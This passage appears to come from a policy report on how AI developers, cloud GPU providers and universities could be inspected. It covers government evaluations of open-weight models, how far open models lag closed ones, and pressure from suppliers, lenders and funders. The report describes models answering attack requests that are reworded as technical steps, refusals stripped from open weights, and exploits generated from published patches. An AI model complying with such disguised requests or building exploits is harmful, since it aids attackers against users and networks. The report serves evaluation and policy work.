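|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed and published | Signed |
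| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Signed; nothing published by March 2025 | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | No | Signed; nothing published by March 2025 | No |
| Hugging Face, Nous Research, Prime Intellect, Reflection AI | Signed | No | No | No |
| Ai2, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi | No | No | No | No |

A "No" in the table does not mean that a company refused. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, Reflection AI was still new when most of the lists opened, and the White House may never have invited the others. Mistral is the most informative case. It campaigns against restrictions on open models, but it accepted a code backed by law and was late in keeping a promise that nobody enforced. If other small laboratories behave like Mistral, they would object to an inspection law, sign up once it applied to them, and neglect any part that had no deadline or penalty.

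### Testing a model after its release

Inspectors can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reported on it in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so the company could not refuse, watch the tests or give the inspectors a better-behaved version.

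CAISI checked that it was running GLM-5.2 properly by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, then compared the model with American and Chinese competitors on programming, science, mathematics and hacking. On 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible steps towards a working attack, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It did significantly worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, although Z.ai had claimed that its programming ability lay between those of two newer Anthropic models. An inspectorate can therefore check a developer's claims remotely, at least when it has tests that the developer has never seen.

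GLM-5.2's safety training led it to refuse most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step. According to The Next Web, SaferAI reported that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set. The results differ partly because a model may reject a request with an obvious criminal purpose but accept the same work when the wording sounds technical.

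A good result on safeguard tests offers little protection when a model's weights are open, because anyone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals. CAISI tested no versions with the refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. To find the worst that users could do, an inspector would have to remove the refusals before testing.

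Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested open models in a similar way, and the two governments jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on hacking tasks, and that its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work. These evaluations are probably the closest thing to an international AI inspection so far, and they took place without a treaty or a site visit.

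Such tests can warn people who defend computer networks, correct a developer's claims and help officials decide what to ask of the next model, but they cannot bring back the one already released. Hugging Face could delete its copy and cloud companies could stop offering the model, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that had released the weights could comply only by ending its own distribution.

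The signatories of the July letter concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should support defenders and regulate proven harms. But proof of harm comes too late to affect the model that caused it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten the delay before its updates reach users, but neither it nor any government can stop people from running GLM-5.3.

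### How far open models lag behind

The case for leaving open-weight developers alone depends partly on their models lagging behind closed ones. If closed models can already do everything an open model can, publishing the open model may add little danger. The latest estimates of the lag vary with the method used and the skill measured.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
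|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the same week that Kimi K2.6 came out. The error ranges of the two April models overlap, so a lag of four months is better read as "a few months".

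AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes in more detail how AISI tested hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner exercises to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it has only a few such networks.

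AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch's October figure suggests that it has not narrowed further, though the two organisations used different tests. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

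Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2, but an attacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with it.

### What the lag means for exemptions

Open-weight models' lag of a few months behind closed models is a poor reason for a permanent exemption. A dangerous ability found in a closed model will probably appear within a year in a model that anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare, and an inspectorate could use it in the same way.

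Thresholds based on revenue or computing power would exempt many of the developers who matter most here. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, but the company's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, far below the $500 million at which the heavier American state duties begin. If that revenue doubled every year, it would pass $500 million in 2028. Xiaomi's open models pose the same kind of risk, but Xiaomi passed that threshold long ago because it also sells phones and cars.

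Computing thresholds have a similar gap, because a model trained below them can score nearly as high as one trained with far more computing. By Epoch's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over half the European threshold. The model scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the previous August with roughly 11 times as much computing. Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but the ratio would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

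An exemption based on a model's abilities would work better. Inspectors would test each leading closed model with its safeguards switched off. If a model had no abilities that called for special control, open-weight developers could publish models up to that level without review. If it could do something dangerous, any developer approaching that level would have to submit its next model for testing before release. At the short end of the estimates, the inspectorate would have about four months to tell those developers and prepare the tests. A model can be behind on average but ahead in one skill, such as biology, so inspectors would have to set a level for each dangerous skill rather than rely on a general index.

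Very few developers would come near such a level. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release but includes a share-price figure from nine days after that date, so a test of that kind seems to take three to five weeks. If a dozen developers each published two leading models a year, testing all 24 at four weeks each would take 96 weeks of work, which two teams could do in a year. The hundreds of thousands of people who adapt existing models would remain exempt unless they added a dangerous skill that the original lacked.

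A four-week review that began when the model was ready would delay the developer's release, stretching a four-month lag to five, and customers who want the newest open model might choose a competitor's. Running the tests during the last weeks of training would avoid most of that delay, provided the inspectors repeated the important ones on the final version.

Testing the model also works in cases where site visits would not. Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model in 2024 on machines across three continents, supplied by about 30 contributors, so inspectors would have found no main site to visit. Its INTELLECT-3, from 2025, began from weights that Z.ai had already published, so Prime Intellect did not have to do the largest training run itself. In both cases, someone could still have tested the finished model before release.

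Review in one country would do little if developers elsewhere published weights freely. Lambert and Xu warn that American limits would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Their warning currently seems right, because the strongest open models are Chinese. An inspection regime for open weights would therefore need the Chinese government's cooperation more than that of any small Western laboratory.

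Beijing has shown some interest in controlling releases. It has sent officials to laboratories to discuss release limits, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls that caused anxiety about the future of Chinese open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, even if it is not doing so now. Such controls could serve commercial or political aims unrelated to safety, but the power to stop a release would also let the government require testing beforehand.

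Publishing a model takes a few minutes and needs no factory or shipment, so a developer determined to avoid the test could just upload it. Fines would deter a company such as Mistral or Z.ai, which has investors and customers, far more than an anonymous group with neither. A stolen model could also be released without review. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. A laboratory waiting for its inspection results would have to guard its weights as carefully as a closed company does. Meta and ten other companies had promised the White House that they would protect their weights, but had no public evidence that they were doing so.

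## Pressure from suppliers, customers, lenders and funders

Besides fines, small operators could face pressure from the organizations they depend on, since most rely on at least one that could make inspection a condition of doing business. Chip makers, large customers, lenders, governments and research funders already set conditions, mostly to control exports or protect data. None of them yet requires an AI inspection, so any forecast has to rest on what they ask for now and how firmly they insist on it.

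### Nvidia and the supply of chips

Nvidia has more power over neoclouds than any other company does, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and neoclouds have few other places to buy them. It could hurt a neocloud just by delaying an order. If each GPU brings in $18,400 a year, a firm waiting for 1,000 of them loses about $50,000 in revenue a day. A 20-day delay would cost it $1 million in revenue, as much as a year of strict inspection might. At a 10% profit margin, it would take a 200-day delay to lose $1 million in profit. The real cost of a delay lies between the lost profit and the lost revenue, because the firm keeps paying for its building while it waits.

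Nvidia also invests in the firms it supplies. It owned close to 13% of CoreWeave in August, according to Fortune (2026), and has put money into Nebius, Lambda and Nscale. It now offers AI clouds a model combining revenue-sharing with credit support. Its written standards for the neoclouds it calls cloud partners cover security, fleet management and telemetry (automatic status readings from servers). An inspectorate that persuaded Nvidia to add a standard chip inventory to that document would reach many neoclouds at once.

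Nvidia's GPU monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can show where GPUs are and was optional when introduced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audits them. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

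TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. The program works on the H100's generation and the next two, but only the two newer generations can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine. A dummy server with copied serial-number stickers would fail that check. Many small providers still rely on H100s, which offer weaker proof.

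The first reactions suggest that firms will comply if doing so helps them get chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia. He said that if promising to adopt the tool won approval for orders, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance work. His company sells servers and does not run a neocloud, so he will not have to deal with the software every day.

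Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. Singapore is about 30 miles across, and the data centres of Johor in Malaysia are just across a narrow strait, so a check that imprecise might not establish which country a chip is in. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to comply.

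Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would be less than 2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The announcement also leaves out American neoclouds. In addition, a chip's location does not show who is using it.

Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, which limits how hard it will push its customers. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that, at a Senate hearing in December, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million on lobbying against his Gain AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia's own site checks also offer little reassurance, since the company had found no sign of diversion at Megaspeed, which is now under criminal investigation.

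Some evidence suggests that Nvidia will restrict its customers' business when it is under US government scrutiny. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, which is unconfirmed, says that Nvidia capped the share of GPUs that clouds could rent out for Chinese AI development. If it is right, Nvidia already influences whom a neocloud may serve, which goes further than most inspection proposals.

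### Bills that would make location checks compulsory

Congress may soon legally require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

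The act may require less of operators than its name suggests. The version that a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March did not require chip makers to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It accepted existing security practices as sufficient and let the Commerce Department waive parts of the rules. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal that each chip sends when it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). CSET found the signal the cheapest of the three. A neocloud with a few staff would probably prefer the signal to site inspections, while one that wanted to conceal violations would prefer sworn statements.

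In March, Nvidia's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. A supplier's claim that a check is impossible is therefore weak evidence when the check might reduce its sales.

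Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify that it has a licence to operate before going online. This would affect any owner of a new American chip, including second-hand buyers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. It also warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips is ending, so restricting chip supply may become less effective before built-in controls are common.

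### Large customers and their audit clauses

A neocloud with one dominant customer has to take that customer's demands seriously. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's IPO filing. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* measures concentration by backlog, the value of signed contracts the company has yet to bill. One customer accounted for 85% of the backlog at the start of 2025, and none accounted for more than 35% at the end.

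But CoreWeave's backlog grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion over the same year, so its largest customer's commitments could have risen from about $13 billion to as much as $23 billion. CoreWeave signed another $21 billion commitment with Meta in March 2026 and a multi-year agreement with Anthropic soon after. By mid-2026 its backlog was $104.2 billion.

Smaller neoclouds can depend even more heavily on a single contract. Nebius agreed in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing worth at least $17.4 billion up to 2031. That averages roughly $3 billion a year, while Nebius's revenue for 2025 was about half a billion dollars. Nscale's commitment to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GPUs was similarly large for a company with few machines running. If Microsoft made inspection a term of these contracts, neither firm could easily refuse.

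European law shows how such a term could pass from one company to the next. Since January 2025, EU banks that rely on an outside technology provider for a critical function have had to include in the contract a right for themselves and their regulator to access, inspect and audit the provider. Under EU data-protection law, a company that processes personal data for someone else must accept audits and impose the same duties on its subcontractors. An AI developer could similarly require a neocloud to admit inspectors and to put the same requirement in its lease with a landlord such as Core Scientific.

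The White House accord might create a demand for such clauses. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed it, and all three rent computing from CoreWeave. To check how much computing one of them had used, an external auditor would need the provider's records as well as the developer's. However, the accord is voluntary and does not oblige its signatories to pass any requirements on to their suppliers.

Large customers may also use their power to resist inspections. They routinely ask neoclouds to prove that their security is sound, which protects the customer. But an AI inspection would examine the customer's own work, so the customer with the most influence over a neocloud would often have the most to lose from one. Microsoft, for example, could reasonably insist that only it and the neocloud see its machines. Customers are therefore likely to support chip counts and security checks but oppose anything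 that exposes a training run, unless the law requires them to accept it.

Customers also lose influence when computing capacity is scarce. A developer that has waited a year for capacity is unlikely to cancel over a missing audit. A provider that rents single GPUs to thousands of customers has none large enough to press it for one.

### Lenders, stock exchanges and insurers

Neoclouds borrow heavily because they pay for chips years before customers have paid for the computing. CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on its data centres in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $2 billion, according to The Information (2026). Many of CoreWeave's loans are secured on its GPUs, as is a $500 million loan that Lambda took out in 2024. A lender with a claim on chips already has reason to want their serial numbers, their locations and proof that nobody has moved them, which is most of what a first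 AI declaration would contain.

A lender could reward a clean inspection with a lower interest rate. CoreWeave says it cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points in 2025, saving around $700 million a year. Suppose a smaller provider bought 1,000 H100s for $31 million and borrowed 70% of that. Cutting its interest rate by three percentage points would save about $650,000 a year, around 12 times the lower estimate of inspection costs ($55,000) and two-thirds of the higher one ($1 million). No lender is known to offer such a discount, and a lender would do so only if it believed that uninspected borrowers were more likely to default.

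Lenders tend to forgive breaches that don't threaten repayment. CoreWeave disclosed in its IPO filing that it had broken some terms of a large loan in 2024 without missing a payment, and that its lenders had waived the breaches. Lenders would probably treat a late AI declaration the same way. A ban on the borrower's business would worry them far more, because idle GPUs earn nothing and lose value quickly. Lenders would therefore do more to help enforce a regime that could shut down machines than one that only required declarations.

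Stock exchanges affect a different set of firms. Several former miners, including IREN, Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Cipher, are listed on Nasdaq, whereas many of the smaller neoclouds are private. Listed companies must describe serious legal risks to investors, so a dispute with inspectors would soon become public. But listing does not guarantee good records. CoreWeave's annual report mentions "material weaknesses" in its financial controls that it still had to fix, and its outside auditor had not yet certified those controls. After it listed, the company also stopped publishing how many GPUs it had, which by then were spread over 43 data centres.

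The threat of losing access to American investors has forced an inspection before. For years China did not let American officials inspect the auditors of Chinese companies with shares in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares if the refusal continued. Beijing gave way in 2022, and inspectors examined audit files in Hong Kong. The precedent is encouraging because the pressure worked even though the companies did not control access to the files, much as a neocloud does not control its customers' data. But the pressure has a limit, since five large state-owned companies announced in August 2022 that they would leave the New York exchange.

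Insurers have long inspected industrial sites. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, because an explosion would cost it money. A data centre's insurer can likewise ask about fire and cooling. But the harm that AI inspection is meant to prevent would mostly fall on people who have no contract with the operator, and insurers have been moving to avoid covering it. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and those that use it have no reason to inspect for the risks it excludes.

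### Export licences and public contracts

The strongest government lever is already in use abroad. Washington's export rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is required when a site gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or owned from there, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The threshold applies to the computing power these customers receive, not to the size of the data centre, so a neocloud with 5,000 GPUs and no such customers needs no licence under this part of the rule.

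A small provider that would ignore a letter from a foreign government still has to answer its chip supplier's questions, because the rule makes the seller responsible for asking them. BIS expects sellers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. After delivery, a data centre that starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount must get authorisation itself.

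The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States can avoid this if the seller files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian neocloud would thus need a licence for chips that an American rival's local branch could buy without one. Host governments are adding their own conditions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

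The validated end-user programme, which the Commerce Department extended to data centres in 2024, also involves site visits. An approved data centre abroad can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, its operator tells the department about its customers and security, keeps an inventory log, files reports and agrees to let American officials inspect the site. This is the closest existing model of an AI facility accepting inspection in exchange for a benefit. Applying suits a company with lawyers and a long series of orders, but a provider buying 500 GPUs once would gain little.

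President Biden's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, was less strict with small buyers. It would have capped exports to most countries but let a buyer order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for most universities and many small neoclouds. The next administration suspended enforcement in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

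Nothing replaced it for about 18 months. During that time, many companies believed they could lawfully rent computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports, with some sarcasm, that BIS now says its 2023 rules had prohibited this all along. This shows small operators that a government can drop a condition, restore it and apply it retroactively. A firm that had built a compliance system for the first rule would have wasted its money, and others will remember that when officials ask them to prepare early for inspection.

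Governments can also withdraw the reward for accepting inspection. In 2025 the Commerce Department revoked the validated status of chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, then approved their supplies one year at a time. An operator might accept inspection for a permanent benefit but hesitate over one that a new administration could cancel.

Public contracts reach fewer small operators. American agencies normally require cloud providers to be approved under FedRAMP, a federal security programme that involves an independent assessment and continued monitoring. The Pentagon has begun to require certified security from its contractors, who must pass the requirement on to subcontractors. Either scheme could add questions about chips and large workloads. But a neocloud that serves only private start-ups can do without government business. A government has more leverage when it is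 also an investor, as Canada's is due to be in Cohere.

### Research grants

Lenders and large customers have little influence over universities, but universities depend on public research money. The safety guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are a useful precedent. An institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant DNA must apply the guidelines to all its research of that kind, including privately funded projects, and must have a committee to review the work. A funder of AI research could similarly make even one grant conditional on a register of every computing cluster on campus.

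Funders of national supercomputers have a second point of control. Research groups usually apply for time on a publicly funded machine such as Isambard-AI, so applicants could be asked how much computing a project will use and for what purpose. The operator could then check the answers against the machine's job records. This would cost far less than inspecting each research group, and it would identify the few academic projects large enough to matter.

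Grant conditions work badly for equipment bought without grant money. A professor can buy gaming graphics cards with a private gift, and the university's central office may not know they exist. Universities would also resist conditions that looked like political control of research. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands on hiring, admissions and other matters. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful. After that dispute, American universities would probably want an AI condition to be narrow, written in advance and the same for everyone.

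### Takeovers

A takeover can bring a small operator under a larger company's rules without any request from an inspector. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face hosts most of the best-known open-weight models, so its owner could ask developers to submit safety test results before uploading a powerful model. Nvidia has not proposed this, and it has reasons not to, since free models increase demand for its chips. Developers who disliked the condition could publish elsewhere, for instance on the Chinese site ModelScope.

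CoreWeave has also been buying smaller companies, including Weights & Biases, whose software many laboratories use to record their training runs. Those records would be valuable to an inspector, but customers would leave if they thought CoreWeave might hand them over without a legal order. CoreWeave also tried to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, but that company's shareholders rejected the offer in October 2025, so the chips and the building that houses them still have separate owners.

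Buying a small laboratory can also change which laws apply to it. Under the Illinois rule on common control, a small laboratory bought by a very large company would immediately meet the state's revenue threshold, though the law would apply only if the laboratory also met the computing threshold. Founders who object to oversight may refuse to sell, or leave after the sale and start another laboratory.

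### Operators that each channel reaches

The table gives a judgement of how much influence each channel has over the four groups, based on their size, location and sources of money.

| Channel | Neoclouds | Former miners | Universities | Smaller laboratories and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Strong, especially outside the US | Strong if they buy GPUs, weak for landlords | Moderate | Weak if they rent |
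| Large customers | Strong for firms with a few big contracts | Strong, through the tenant | Hardly any | Some, from business customers |
| Lenders | Strong | Strong | Hardly any | Weak, since most rely on investors |
| Stock exchanges | Listed firms only | Strong, since many are listed | None | A few |
| Export licences | Strong abroad | Strong for those with sites abroad | Some abroad | Mostly indirect, through their cloud provider |
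| Public contracts | Some | Few | Some | Some |
| Research grants | None | None | Strong | A few non-profits |
| Takeovers | Growing | Some | None | Strong for firms with investors, none for volunteers |

Cloud providers could pass pressure on to laboratories that own no chips. If a neocloud's supplier or lender demanded usage records, the neocloud would ask its customers for them, and a laboratory would have to supply them or find another provider. This works only for computing the laboratory rents, and only while most providers ask for the same records.

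This pressure is weakest against operators that need nothing from the firms and governments applying it. Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, which largely bars American companies from selling it advanced chips. Washington has little left to withhold from it, and in January 2026 the company said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei's chips. Beijing, however, has influence over Z.ai's chips, electricity and licences that no Western supplier can match. A neocloud that runs second-hand H100s and has repaid its loans is also hard to pressure, although it will need a supplier again when its chips wear out or become outdated.

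None of these channels reaches someone who modifies a published model on gaming cards at home, or volunteers who pool their machines under assumed names. They have no lender, grant or large contract, and they can buy graphics cards in a shop. The channels also don't reach owners of smuggled chips, because those owners cannot show their hardware to a bank or insurer without exposing how they got it.
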